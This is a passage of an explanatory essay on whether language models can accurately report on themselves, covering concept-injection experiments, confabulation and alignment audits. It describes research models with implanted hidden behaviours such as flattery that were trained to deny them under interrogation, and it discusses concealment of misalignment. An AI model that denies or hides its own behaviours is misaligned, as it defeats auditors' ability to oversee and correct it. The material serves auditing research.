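# Language model introspection as a partial signal: what models can report about themselves, and how audits and adapters draw it out

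## What would it mean for a language model to report on itself accurately?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about themselves as fluently as questions about anything else. A self-report is anything a model says about its own states, processes or behaviour, whether true or false. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, use "introspection" only for self-reports that are accurate and arise from the internal fact they describe. Current models introspect only inconsistently. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found signs of introspection, most of all in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two Anthropic models from 2025, but described failure as the norm.

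Much of the practical interest comes from alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. Suppose an auditor asks a fine-tuned model (one given extra training after its usual training) whether it has any unusual habits, and the answer is no.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for auditors to examine. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Behaviours that researchers train in on purpose are called implanted behaviours. They are convenient to study because the researchers already know which behaviour each model has.

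The "no" might be true. The original Llama would be right to answer "no", and an auditor who doesn't know which copy is running can't rule out that it's the original.

An inaccurate self-report might also come from ignorance. Atkinson and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to choose between products on behalf of invented characters, each with hidden numerical preferences, and then asked it to state the preferences it was using. Early in training, its choices already followed the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated preferences correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). At a later checkpoint, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. An auditor questioning the early checkpoint would have got wrong answers even though the model was not hiding anything.

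A model may also have been trained to deny a fact about itself. The AuditBench models often confessed to their behaviours when asked immediately after those behaviours were implanted. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected confessions through automated interrogation, had another model rewrite them without the revealing parts, and trained on the rewrites. Confessions became much rarer, but the behaviours remained. Concealment proper occurs when a model represents a fact about itself and withholds it because disclosure would interfere with something it is pursuing. Sheshadri and colleagues added the denial training because more capable models might hide misalignment in this way. Trained denial and concealment look the same in a single chat, but unfamiliar questions would presumably distinguish them, since a concealing model could adapt to those questions and a model trained to deny might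 not.

### The machinery

The behaviour and the denial in an AuditBench model began as two separate sets of numbers, and seeing how takes a little background.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers; Qwen3-14B, for instance, has 40. Each layer reads the list, computes something and adds the result back in. The running sum is the residual stream, and the numbers at any given layer are the model's activations. After the last layer the model gives every possible next token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and converts the scores to probabilities:

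*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

*T* is the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the text predictable when low and erratic when high. Software then draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the layers again. *T* takes effect only after the layers have run.

Researchers can change a model's activations as well as read them. To make a steering vector, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one set of activations from the other. Lindsey made an "all caps" vector by subtracting the activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt in capital letters. Sheshadri and colleagues made an "honesty" vector from two versions of a prompt about a childcare adviser who has been told to play down parents' worries. The adviser admits this when asked in one version and denies it in the other. Adding such a vector *v* to the residual stream, *h* → *h*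 + *αv*, pushes the model towards the concept, and *α* sets how strongly. In concept injection, researchers add a vector in this way and then ask the model whether it notices anything.

Activations last only while the model is processing a text. The weights, which are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, persist between texts, and training changes them. A pretrained model is trained only to continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, commonly by two methods. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a set of example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

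Retraining every weight takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use a LoRA adapter. This leaves each weight matrix *W* unchanged and learns a small correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, *W* holds about 67 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 (*B* has eight columns and *A* eight rows) needs about 131,000. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one adapter to produce the behaviour, froze it, trained a second to produce the denial, and added the two corrections together. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) use an adapter for the opposite purpose in *Introspection Adapters*, training one that makes many different fine-tuned models describe what they learned. The starting model is the one from which all these fine-tuned copies are made. In both projects it was usually Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which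 had already been through post-training.

### States and traits

Shenoy and colleagues distinguish two kinds of introspection. State introspection is about what is happening inside the model now, such as which concept is active in the residual stream. Trait introspection is about lasting tendencies, such as a habit acquired in fine-tuning. The auditor's question about unusual habits tests trait introspection, while concept injection tests state introspection, so success at one is weak evidence about the other.

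Reports about traits and reports about states also go wrong differently. A model may have stored a fact about one of its traits and could recite it without examining the trait itself, much as people know their blood type without sensing it. It can't have learned in training that someone added a vector for "bread" to its activations a moment ago. However, an outsider can usually establish a trait by watching behaviour for long enough, while establishing a state requires access to the activations.

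### Confabulation, in models and in people

Auditors have to deal with confabulated reports as well as missing ones. A confabulation is a plausible self-report that was not caused by the fact it describes. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description had six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini cannot do before it replies. Comșa and Shanahan take the description to be mimicry, since the training text is full of people explaining how they write.

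People can also misreport why they did something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, and that they can fail to notice a stimulus that influenced them, or notice it without realizing it had an effect. In its best-known demonstration, shoppers judging clothes laid out in a row picked the rightmost item about four times as often as the leftmost. They said they chose it for the quality of the fabric and denied that its position had affected their choice.

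In a less famous study, Nisbett and Wilson asked outsiders to guess which lists of words would influence which answers. The outsiders' guesses closely matched what the subjects believed had influenced them, but had no relation to what actually had. Both groups seem to have relied on the same common-sense theory of how minds work. A language model is trained on an enormous number of such theories, so the obvious worry is that it will explain its own answers the same way.

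Psychologists challenged the result. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the review selective and argues that agreement between observers and subjects is a confounded test of whether subjects have access. This second objection seems fair in general, since a stranger may correctly guess what a subject does know, but it has less force where both were wrong. Ericsson and Simon defended verbal reports in 1984 as a rich source of data when combined with other kinds, a view that *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts with Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism. A reader of the essay *The limits of introspection* also checked the original paper and found that one popular example from the 1977 review, about a placebo pill and tolerance of electric shocks, rests on unpublished data. These objections still leave the point that matters here, which is that people can explain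 their own behaviour fluently and sincerely and be wrong without realising it.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness only if it passes four tests.

The description has to be accurate. Gemini's account of reading aloud fails here, as does a model that claims to know something it doesn't.

A model's report on its own state has to be grounded, meaning that it causally depends on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey's example of an ungrounded report is a model correctly calling itself a transformer-based language model because training taught it the phrase. Researchers usually test grounding by changing something in the model and checking that the report changes to match, but *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* points out that the change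 may affect the report without acting through the state being reported. For example, fine-tuning a model to take risks may also teach it the sentence "I am risk-seeking". If the tendency to take risks were then removed on its own, the model would still say the sentence.

The third criterion, internality, requires that the state influence the report without going through text the model has already produced. For example, a model may notice from its own strange replies that a user has talked it out of its safety training. This is useful, but it fails the criterion because the model is relying on text that anyone else could read. *Introspection in LLMs*, a post on LessWrong, argues against this restriction. It says that excluding output confines introspection to a single pass through the model's layers, which limits how much thinking the model can do. It also says that the difficulty of telling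 inner knowledge from inference is a measurement problem, not a reason to narrow the concept. The objection is somewhat persuasive now that many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, requires a model to register a thought as a thought before reporting it. Suppose we stimulate a model so that it is inclined to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and the stimulation supplies the last word. The sentence is accurate and grounded, and no earlier output revealed the answer, but nothing in the model registered the thought as a thought before the word came out. Lindsey therefore asks whether the model notices any unexpected thought, because an inclination to say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and does not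 claim to have shown the representation itself.

Researchers now often refer to these criteria. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), for example, adopts all four. It keeps the visible text fixed while altering hidden states, so any change in the report must have an internal source.

### Rival standards

Comșa and Shanahan require much less. Under their lightweight definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. Their positive example concerns sampling temperature. When asked directly to estimate its temperature, Gemini Pro 1.0 mostly responded that it had none. They then prompted it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote of relentless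 hordes stampeding for love and answered HIGH. The temperature affected the sentence, which affected the answer, so the report meets the causal requirement. It would fail Lindsey's third criterion, but Comșa and Shanahan accept that. Their definition matches one family of philosophical accounts, which hold that people also know their own minds largely by applying to themselves the methods they use to understand others. Comșa and Shanahan take no position on whether those accounts are right about people.

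Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, give a counterexample to the lightweight definition. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes, and he correctly announces that he has a fever. The definition counts this as introspection, but few people would. Song and colleagues propose that introspection requires privileged access, meaning that it must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the everyday example of hunger, which the hungry person feels and everyone else has to infer.

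They also reran the temperature task on four models from OpenAI and Google, with settings from 0 to 2 and instructions to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judging their own temperature did no better than other models given the same prompt and sentence, and neither beat chance. The reports were therefore unreliable and showed no privileged access. The task is a little unfair as a test of introspection in general, because temperature is applied after the layers have finished and a model has no internal access to it. But it works as an argument about how to define introspection, because a self-report that any observer could match gives an auditor nothing beyond what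 a second model reading the transcript would give.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, define introspection as knowledge that comes from internal states and that the training data neither contains nor implies. They too test it by comparing a model with an outsider. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes introspection as a model's reasoning, hidden within its computation, about its own policy, meaning how it tends to respond.

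In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A language model uses its activations for everything it does. It reads the sentiment of a film review off them, for example, and that isn't considered introspection. Singh and colleagues also require second-order computation, in which one state represents a fact about another, such as that the model produced an answer by guessing. They compare this to reflection in programming, where a program can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on those descriptions, as well as use the values themselves.

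Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations exceeds a threshold. The rule could be accurate, and its output depends on the internal state without relying on earlier text. It also answers the yes-or-no question that Lindsey uses as indirect evidence of the fourth criterion. But it only detects that a threshold has been crossed, and doesn't represent the model's own processing. Self-simulation also passes the weaker test and fails the stronger one. A model asked whether its reply to some prompt would be an even number might silently work out the reply and inspect it. This would use information no outsider has, but it wouldn't require the model to represent anything about its own processing. Singh and colleagues concede that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers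 disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They expect an answer to need evidence from the model's internal organisation as well as from its behaviour.

### Does there have to be a self?

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, raises an objection that would stand however accurate a model's self-reports became. Introspection gives a subject knowledge of its own mental states, and Zakharova argues that a language model has no subject that lasts long enough to have mental states. Each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre. The impression of one continuous speaker is like a fictional character's diary, which may be full of self-examination although the character never existed.

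Zakharova's second argument doesn't assume that introspection requires a lasting subject. People can't be wrong about whose pain they feel, though they can be wrong about whose bleeding arm they see in a tangle of rugby players. On this view, genuine introspection rules out the same kind of mistake. A model's self-reports don't, because they rest on text that would support the same conclusion about another system. Comșa and Shanahan had noticed a version of this problem, since any model can continue another's conversation as if it had been there from the start. They tried to limit the problem by asking for the whole report within a single response. Zakharova also objects that the kind of self-monitoring they describe is everywhere, including in systems that nobody thinks introspect.

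An audit can rely on a model's self-reports even if the model has no self. Zakharova allows that a system might report reliably on its internal states, with a causal link that researchers had checked, and calls this functional self-monitoring, which would be enough for an audit. Lindsey leaves aside whether models have subjective experience and argues that even a purely functional ability could make their behaviour more transparent and, more speculatively, could help them deceive. An auditor can also do without second-order representation, provided the model reports a state when it is present. Grounding, meaning that the report depends on the state itself, is harder to give up. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* argues that stored self-knowledge can't cover every situation in advance, and that a grounded report is more likely to stay accurate in situations that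 training didn't cover.

Misidentification still matters to auditors, because a report can be reliable about the wrong thing. The AuditBench models respond as a character called PRISM-4. Half of them learned their behaviour from demonstrations in chat transcripts, and the other half from fictional documents, 40,000 for each behaviour, describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed it. When a model trained on documents admits that it flatters people, it may be reporting its own disposition or repeating what it read about the character. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the models trained on documents confess more readily than those trained on demonstrations, even after denial training, as one would expect if some of the confessions are recitation.

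## Can a model notice a concept planted in its activations?

Concept injection avoids the problem of recitation because the researcher creates the fact just before asking about it. The researcher therefore also knows the right answer.

### How an injection works

Lindsey starts with a word, say "dust". The model reads the request "Tell me about dust", and Lindsey records its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. These numbers hold something about dust, but also a great deal that any such request would produce. To remove the shared part, Lindsey makes the same recording for 100 other words, including gondolas, vinegar and courage, and subtracts the average:

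*v*(dust) = *a*(dust) − (1/100) Σ *a*(*b*)

Here *a* stands for the recorded activations, and *b* runs over the 100 baseline words.

In the first message of a new conversation, the user claims to be a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half the trials, with the other half as controls. After a scripted "Ok." from the model, the user announces Trial 1 and asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before the words "Trial 1" until the reply ends, the software adds *αv* to the residual stream at the layer where Lindsey recorded the vector. The vector is therefore present throughout the model's answer but not while the model reads the explanation.

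Lindsey tried strengths (*α*) of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spaced through each model, with 50 trials for each combination and concepts drawn from a list of 50 words. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. A successful reply had to be coherent, claim to notice an injected thought, and name the right concept or a closely related one. A reply failed if it mentioned the concept before claiming to notice an injected thought, because the model could have inferred the injection by reading its own words.

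Later researchers often score detection and identification separately. The detection rate is the share of injection trials in which the model claims to notice something, and the false positive rate is the share of control trials in which it makes the same claim. Identification means naming the concept correctly.

### One trial, and some failures

In one example, a vector for "dust" was injected at strength 2, about two thirds of the way through the layers of Claude Opus 4.1. Without the vector, the model answered that it detected no injected thought. With it, the model replied that it noticed something unusual, "a distinct sense of 'dust' that feels artificially prominent". It then described dryness and fine granular matter, and concluded that it did detect an injected thought, which appeared to be about dust.

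This reply passes because it claims to notice something unusual before it names the concept. But the experiment confirms only that there was an injection and that the concept was dust. It doesn't test whether dust "felt" prominent or artificial, and Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishment.

At high strength, the same concept made the model write of a faint speck of dust, as though it could see one. When injections were weak, the model usually denied detecting anything. With "ocean" injected, it also denied detecting anything, but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. With "amphitheaters" injected at a later layer, it began to describe its state as typical, wrote "amphitheaters", stopped, and then reported the injection. That report was correct, but the model could have inferred it from the word it had just written.

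### How often Claude models succeed

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey saw no false positives from any of the production models (those released to the public) in 100 control trials. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%.

The 20% is probably a slight overestimate, since Lindsey picked the best settings after seeing the results. A similar test on models that read images as well as text, reported in *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much this matters. With settings chosen using 50 concepts, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, succeeded 38% of the time on those concepts and 33% on 100 new ones. On the other hand, Lindsey told VentureBeat that his experiments were "kind of on hard mode", because they require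 something the model never met in training.

The two Opus models did best, but success among the other Claude models was not closely related to general capability. Pretrained models had fairly high false positive rates, and none scored above zero once Lindsey subtracted these from their success rates. Some "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic post-trained to avoid refusals, also claimed to detect injections that hadn't happened. Post-training evidently affects how readily a model claims to detect something, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate.

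Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. The vectors might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so Lindsey injected them while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. The rate of "yes" did not rise. A vector might also make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as dust, and claiming to detect it would be the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that a model detecting nothing could talk about any concept, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

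Random vectors had less effect than concept vectors. Opus 4.1 noticed none until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it noticed 9 in 100. So the direction of the disturbance matters as well as its size. However, reversed concept vectors (*−v* in place of *v*) worked about as well as the originals at strength 4. The words the model offered for them, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made up the words, but thinks the detections could still be genuine.

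Whether a model reports an injected concept depends partly on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the rate of "yes" from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

### Thoughts, text and intentions

The vectors come from activations produced by a written request, so an injection might make the model hallucinate text. To test this, Lindsey injected a concept over an unrelated sentence and asked the model in one run what word it thought of while reading the sentence, and in another to copy the sentence exactly. A judge matched the reported word to one of ten candidates, so chance was 10%. Across 50 pairings of sentence and concept, all the models got both answers right well above chance, and the two Opus models again did best. The Opus models did substantially worse when Lindsey removed the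 instruction "Answer immediately", so the ability may be narrow. The question also asks for a word, and the vector could make the model say one without the model noticing anything.

Injected concepts are harder to distinguish from the contents of an image. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed Gemma a blank grey image while injecting a concept, and in 22.7% of trials it listed the concept as a visible object. Doubling the injection strength raised this to 51%. The rate at which Gemma detected and named the injected concept without also claiming to see it fell from 34.7% to 2.7% when the image contained an unrelated object.

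In another experiment, Lindsey didn't tell the model about injection. Lindsey asked what word came to mind on reading a sentence about a crooked painting, and prefilled the answer "bread", which means writing it into the model's turn. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Normally the model apologised and called the word an accident. But if Lindsey retroactively injected "bread" into the activations over the earlier sentence, the model often accepted the word as intended. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes how the model even invented a reason, a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the painting.

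Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentence and word. Injecting a different word, or injecting the right word after the prefill, didn't have the same effect. The model's judgment about its own intention therefore seems to depend on a trace in its activations of what it was about to say, as well as on the visible text, though its explanation for that intention was confabulated. The effect peaked at a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1, and injecting at the layer that worked best for noticing concepts had no effect. Lindsey takes this as a sign of several narrow mechanisms rather than one general faculty.

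The last experiment concerns control. Lindsey told models to write out a given sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them, and measured how closely the activations *h* lined up with the aquarium vector *v*:

cos(*h*, *v*) = (*h* · *v*) / (|*h*| |*v*|)

The value is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In every model, the concept was stronger under "think" than under "don't think", and in most it stayed above baseline even under "don't think". Promising a reward for thinking about the word, or threatening punishment, produced a very similar gap. In Opus 4.1 the concept faded to baseline by the final layer, but in the older Claude 3 models it was still present there and could influence the next word. Lindsey concedes that none of this need involve introspection, since a model can follow an instruction about its activations without being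 able to report on them.

### Noticing without knowing what

Lindsey's main success rate combines noticing an injected concept with naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately. They repeated the experiment on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using Lindsey's 50 words and 771 more nouns, for a total of 61,575 injection trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama.

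| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate at any layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Highest rate of correct naming at any layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False positives in control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong names | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The rates leave out garbled and off-topic replies, which strong injections often produce. The control samples are small, so zero false positives out of 30 is still consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%.

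A bigger reason for caution is that injection may make a model more willing to agree, which uninjected controls can't reveal. Lederman and Mahowald therefore injected Qwen and asked it about things that were false or that it had no way of knowing. At many layers, Qwen said that another model had been injected as often as it said that it had been injected itself. Even at layer 30, where its detection rate peaked, a strong injection led it to claim in 29% of trials that it could feel hands, and to agree in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it still said "yes" more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so some sensitivity remains, but the 53.9% figure overstates it.

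In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the gap between self-reports and reports about another model as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. But the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they wrote equally long prompts about Qwen itself, detection at the early layers fell with those prompts too, and they lost confidence in that interpretation.

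They now defend a content-agnostic account of detection. On this account, the model has an internal signal that something unusual has happened, but the signal doesn't identify the concept, and any name the model gives it comes from somewhere else. Whether such a signal counts as introspection is also disputed.

Qwen named an unrelated concept on 4,733 occasions, and on 3,542 of them it said "apple". When asked to "Name a word" with no injection, Qwen gives "apple" a 97% probability, so it seems to detect a disturbance and then name a default word. Llama's wrong names are harder to explain, because "apple" was also the most common one even though Llama gives it only a 0.01% probability on the same request. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong names were on average more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts that Lederman and Mahowald had injected.

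They argue that a signal carrying content would have produced near misses. Their scoring weakens this argument somewhat, because they told the grading model to be very lenient and accept any word with a related meaning, such as "cold" for "snow". Near misses therefore counted as correct, so the names marked wrong were bound to look unrelated. Lenient grading can't explain the gap between the detection and naming rates, since it can only have narrowed that gap.

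### How steering can supply the right name

If a model can detect that a concept was injected but not which one, steering could explain why it sometimes names the concept correctly. Injecting a vector makes the model more likely to say the associated word, whether or not it has noticed anything. At a temperature of 1, raising a word's score by *δ* multiplies its odds of coming next by *e*^*δ*. Suppose that "dust" has a one-in-a-thousand chance of following "the injected thought is about", and that the vector raises its score by 6. Its odds rise about 400-fold, and its probability rises to roughly 29%. The model would then name the concept correctly quite often without having detected which concept was injected.

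Anthropic had accepted part of this objection, saying that the interesting result was the model noticing something before it began to talk about the concept. Lindsey's judging rule answers the objection for that result by requiring the model to claim it notices something before it mentions the concept. The rule doesn't answer the objection for the name, because the vector is still acting on the model when it writes the name.

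Lederman and Mahowald tested this by stopping the injection at the end of the user's question. Qwen's detection rate barely changed. Its mentions of the concept fell sharply for injections at layers 50 to 90, but did not fall significantly at layers 20 to 40, which include the layer where detection peaked. For those earlier layers, whatever trace the injection left in the question seems to have been enough for Qwen to mention the concept.

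Priming also separated detection from naming. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the concept itself, such as "Bread.", which gives away the answer. Neither model produced a false positive when there was no injection. When there was an injection, Qwen's naming rate rose by as much as 17.7 percentage points at a single layer (from 6.1% to 23.8%), while its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 points.

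The timing of Qwen's answers supports the same conclusion. Its wrong names appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones took about 15 words when the concept was injected at layer 20 and 43 when it was injected at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model says "apple" first unless the steering has had time to overcome it. They compare this pattern to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people get a real signal that something happened and add a story afterwards. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found that naming a concept depends on mechanisms in later layers that are largely separate from those that detect it.

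### Evidence that names can be more than steering

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured how often steering alone produces the right word. They gave Gemma the same injections but asked only for the main object in the image and the first word that came to mind. Gemma gave the exact concept in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when they asked about injected thoughts. If the injection only made Gemma more likely to say the word, it should have done so with both prompts. The size of the gap may depend on the wording, though. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, Qwen's probability of saying "apple" ranged from 2% to 97% across differently worded requests for a word.

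Of the five models that followed the comparison prompt, only Gemma named concepts more often when asked about thoughts. Qwen3-VL-8B reported detecting 61% of injections but named only 3.3% of the concepts, fewer than the 8.7% it produced under steering alone.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts into earlier context and removed the steering before the answer began, so the model wrote nothing while the injection was active. Lederman and Mahowald accept that enough information survives for the model to pick the concept from a list, but reply that this information could persist without the model recognising the concept as an injected thought.

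Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) makes the steering explanation harder to apply. It uses vectors that each make a particular word more likely later in a text, on average across many contexts. The researchers prefilled Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. Without an injection, the model went on to name "elephant". When they injected one of these vectors during the user's question only, it named the injected concept in most trials. Injecting "lightning" made the model say "lightning" only where its reply called for the content of the thought.

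The researchers then split ordinary concept vectors, made with Lindsey's method, into a part built from these word-linked vectors and a remainder. The word-linked part held only 6–7% of the variance, but injecting it led the model to name the concept correctly almost as often as injecting the pure word vectors did. The remainder rarely led to correct names, even at several times the strength. So, at least in Sonnet 4.5, the content of an earlier injection can reach a later report through a small part of the vector. The prefilled reply already claimed a detection, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses that content to notice the injection.

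## Do those detections show introspection, or only a sense that something is odd?

If steering can supply the right name, the case for introspection rests mostly on the model's report that it notices something. Lindsey's best models passed in about a fifth of injection trials and raised no false alarms. Several groups have since looked for simpler explanations for such reports.

### A push towards "yes"

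An injection might simply disturb the model's answer to any question at all. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They injected a concept while the model read a sentence, asked whether it had detected an injected thought there, and compared the scores of the two possible answers:

*d* = *z*(YES) − *z*(NO)

If "yes" and "no" are the only two answers, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + *e*^−*d*). Without an injection, *d* was −3.96, so the chance of "yes" was about 2%. Their strongest injection, at the first layer, raised *d* by 3.19 on average, which brings the chance to about 32%. After correcting for the model's initial preference for "no", they scored its detection accuracy at 97.3%.

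Then they made the same injections while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and *d* rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question were almost identical (correlation 0.999), so the 97.3% was not evidence of detection.

Lindsey had run a similar control on Claude and found no rise in "yes" answers. But Lindsey counted answers, and the online post *Introspection or entropy?* argues that counting can hide a shift in the scores. Suppose an injection adds 4 to *d* on every question. If *d* starts at −3, the chance of "yes" goes from 5% to 73%. If it starts at −10, as it might for a question like whether the Earth is flat, the chance goes from 0.005% to 0.25%, and a researcher counting answers would probably never see a "yes".

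The post measured *d* in 14 open models. On average, injection shifted answers to the detection question about as much as answers to factual questions (a difference of 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163). But the difference varied a lot between models. It was 4.14 in Qwen-1.7B, where the detection answers shifted much more than the factual ones, and −2.83 in Qwen-32B, where they shifted much less. An average near zero doesn't rule out detection in some of the models, though it's hard to see why a tiny Qwen would introspect better than a large one.

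The post's own explanation is that injection weakens whatever preference the model started with, so a firm "no" drifts towards "yes" and a firm "yes" should drift towards "no". The post tested this by asking the reverse questions, such as whether the Earth is round and whether this was a control trial. In several models, including Gemma-27B, injection did weaken the correct "yes" about the Earth. Other models didn't fit the explanation. Gemma-1B moved towards "yes" on both questions, and an injection made Qwen-14B more likely to say that nothing had been injected. The pattern is clearer across individual questions, where the size and direction of the shift largely follow the starting preference.

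*Latent Introspection* has one result that fits this account and one that doesn't. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Weakening the model's preference for "no" could produce the same rise. With a poetic document instead, the probability of "yes" was 47% without an injection, and injection lowered it. The model had almost no preference for "no" left to weaken, so something else must have caused the drop, although a lower probability of "yes" after an injection does not count as successful detection.

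### Asking where instead of whether

A general push towards "yes" can't help a model identify which sentence contains an injection. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten short sentences, injected a concept over one of them, and had the model complete a statement about which one it was. Each sentence took a turn as the target, so always choosing the same position would score 10%. Llama scored 88% at the best setting. They also injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. Llama scored up to 83%, against 50% for guessing. So Llama could locate an injection and identify the stronger of two, even though it couldn't tell whether an injection was present. Both abilities appeared with injections in the early layers but fell to chance at later ones.

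*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), which credits the localization task to Godet, adopts both tasks as "confound-free" measures of introspection. That description seems too strong. Hahami and colleagues examined the model's attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. When they injected a concept at layer 2, every head in layer 3 attended most strongly to the right sentence. They conclude that localization relies on general-purpose mechanisms. A model that attends mostly to one sentence might name that sentence whatever the question was.

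Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested whether models can detect disturbances that carry no concept. Dropout sets each number in a layer's output to zero with probability *p* and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − *p*). Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to each number. The researchers disturbed the activations for one of two sentences in eight open models and asked each model which sentence was affected. All eight reached at least about 80% accuracy, and most reached 100%.

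For the control, they disturbed one of two sentences on different topics and asked the model an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would get half of these right. At the strengths they later used, accuracy stayed at 95% or higher.

This rules out the simplest version of the worry. But a model can tell from the text which sentence is about animals, and it can't tell from the text which one the researchers disturbed. When the text doesn't contain the answer, the model may pick whichever sentence seems strange. It would still be responding to its own activations, since the visible words are ordinary, but it may not recognize that the strangeness is in its activations rather than in the sentence.

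Fornasiere and colleagues also returned to yes-or-no questions, showing a model one sentence and asking whether they had applied a perturbation. Without one, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the top of the usable range, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. Weakening a preference for "no" could raise the rate to about 50%, but not to 95.9%. The controls included questions with no knowable answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads, because a model has no firm belief that would keep it from saying "yes" to them. The answers followed each model's general leaning, and Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that the disturbance alone doesn't explain the rise in "yes" answers.

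Two of the eight models could also tell, to some degree, whether the disturbance was dropout or noise. Qwen3-32B preferred the word "dropout" so strongly that it named noise correctly in only 14.5% of trials at the highest strength. When the options were the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", it had no strong preference and identified noise 86.7% of the time. Its accuracy rose with strength for both disturbances. Fornasiere and colleagues also tried 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", and none produced the same pattern. A sense that something is odd wouldn't be enough to tell the disturbances apart, because both are odd. The researchers can't explain how the model connects the disturbance to the right word. They also point out that a model that recognised dropout might behave differently in training, because developers often use dropout in training and switch it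 off afterwards.

### Prompts that imitate an injection

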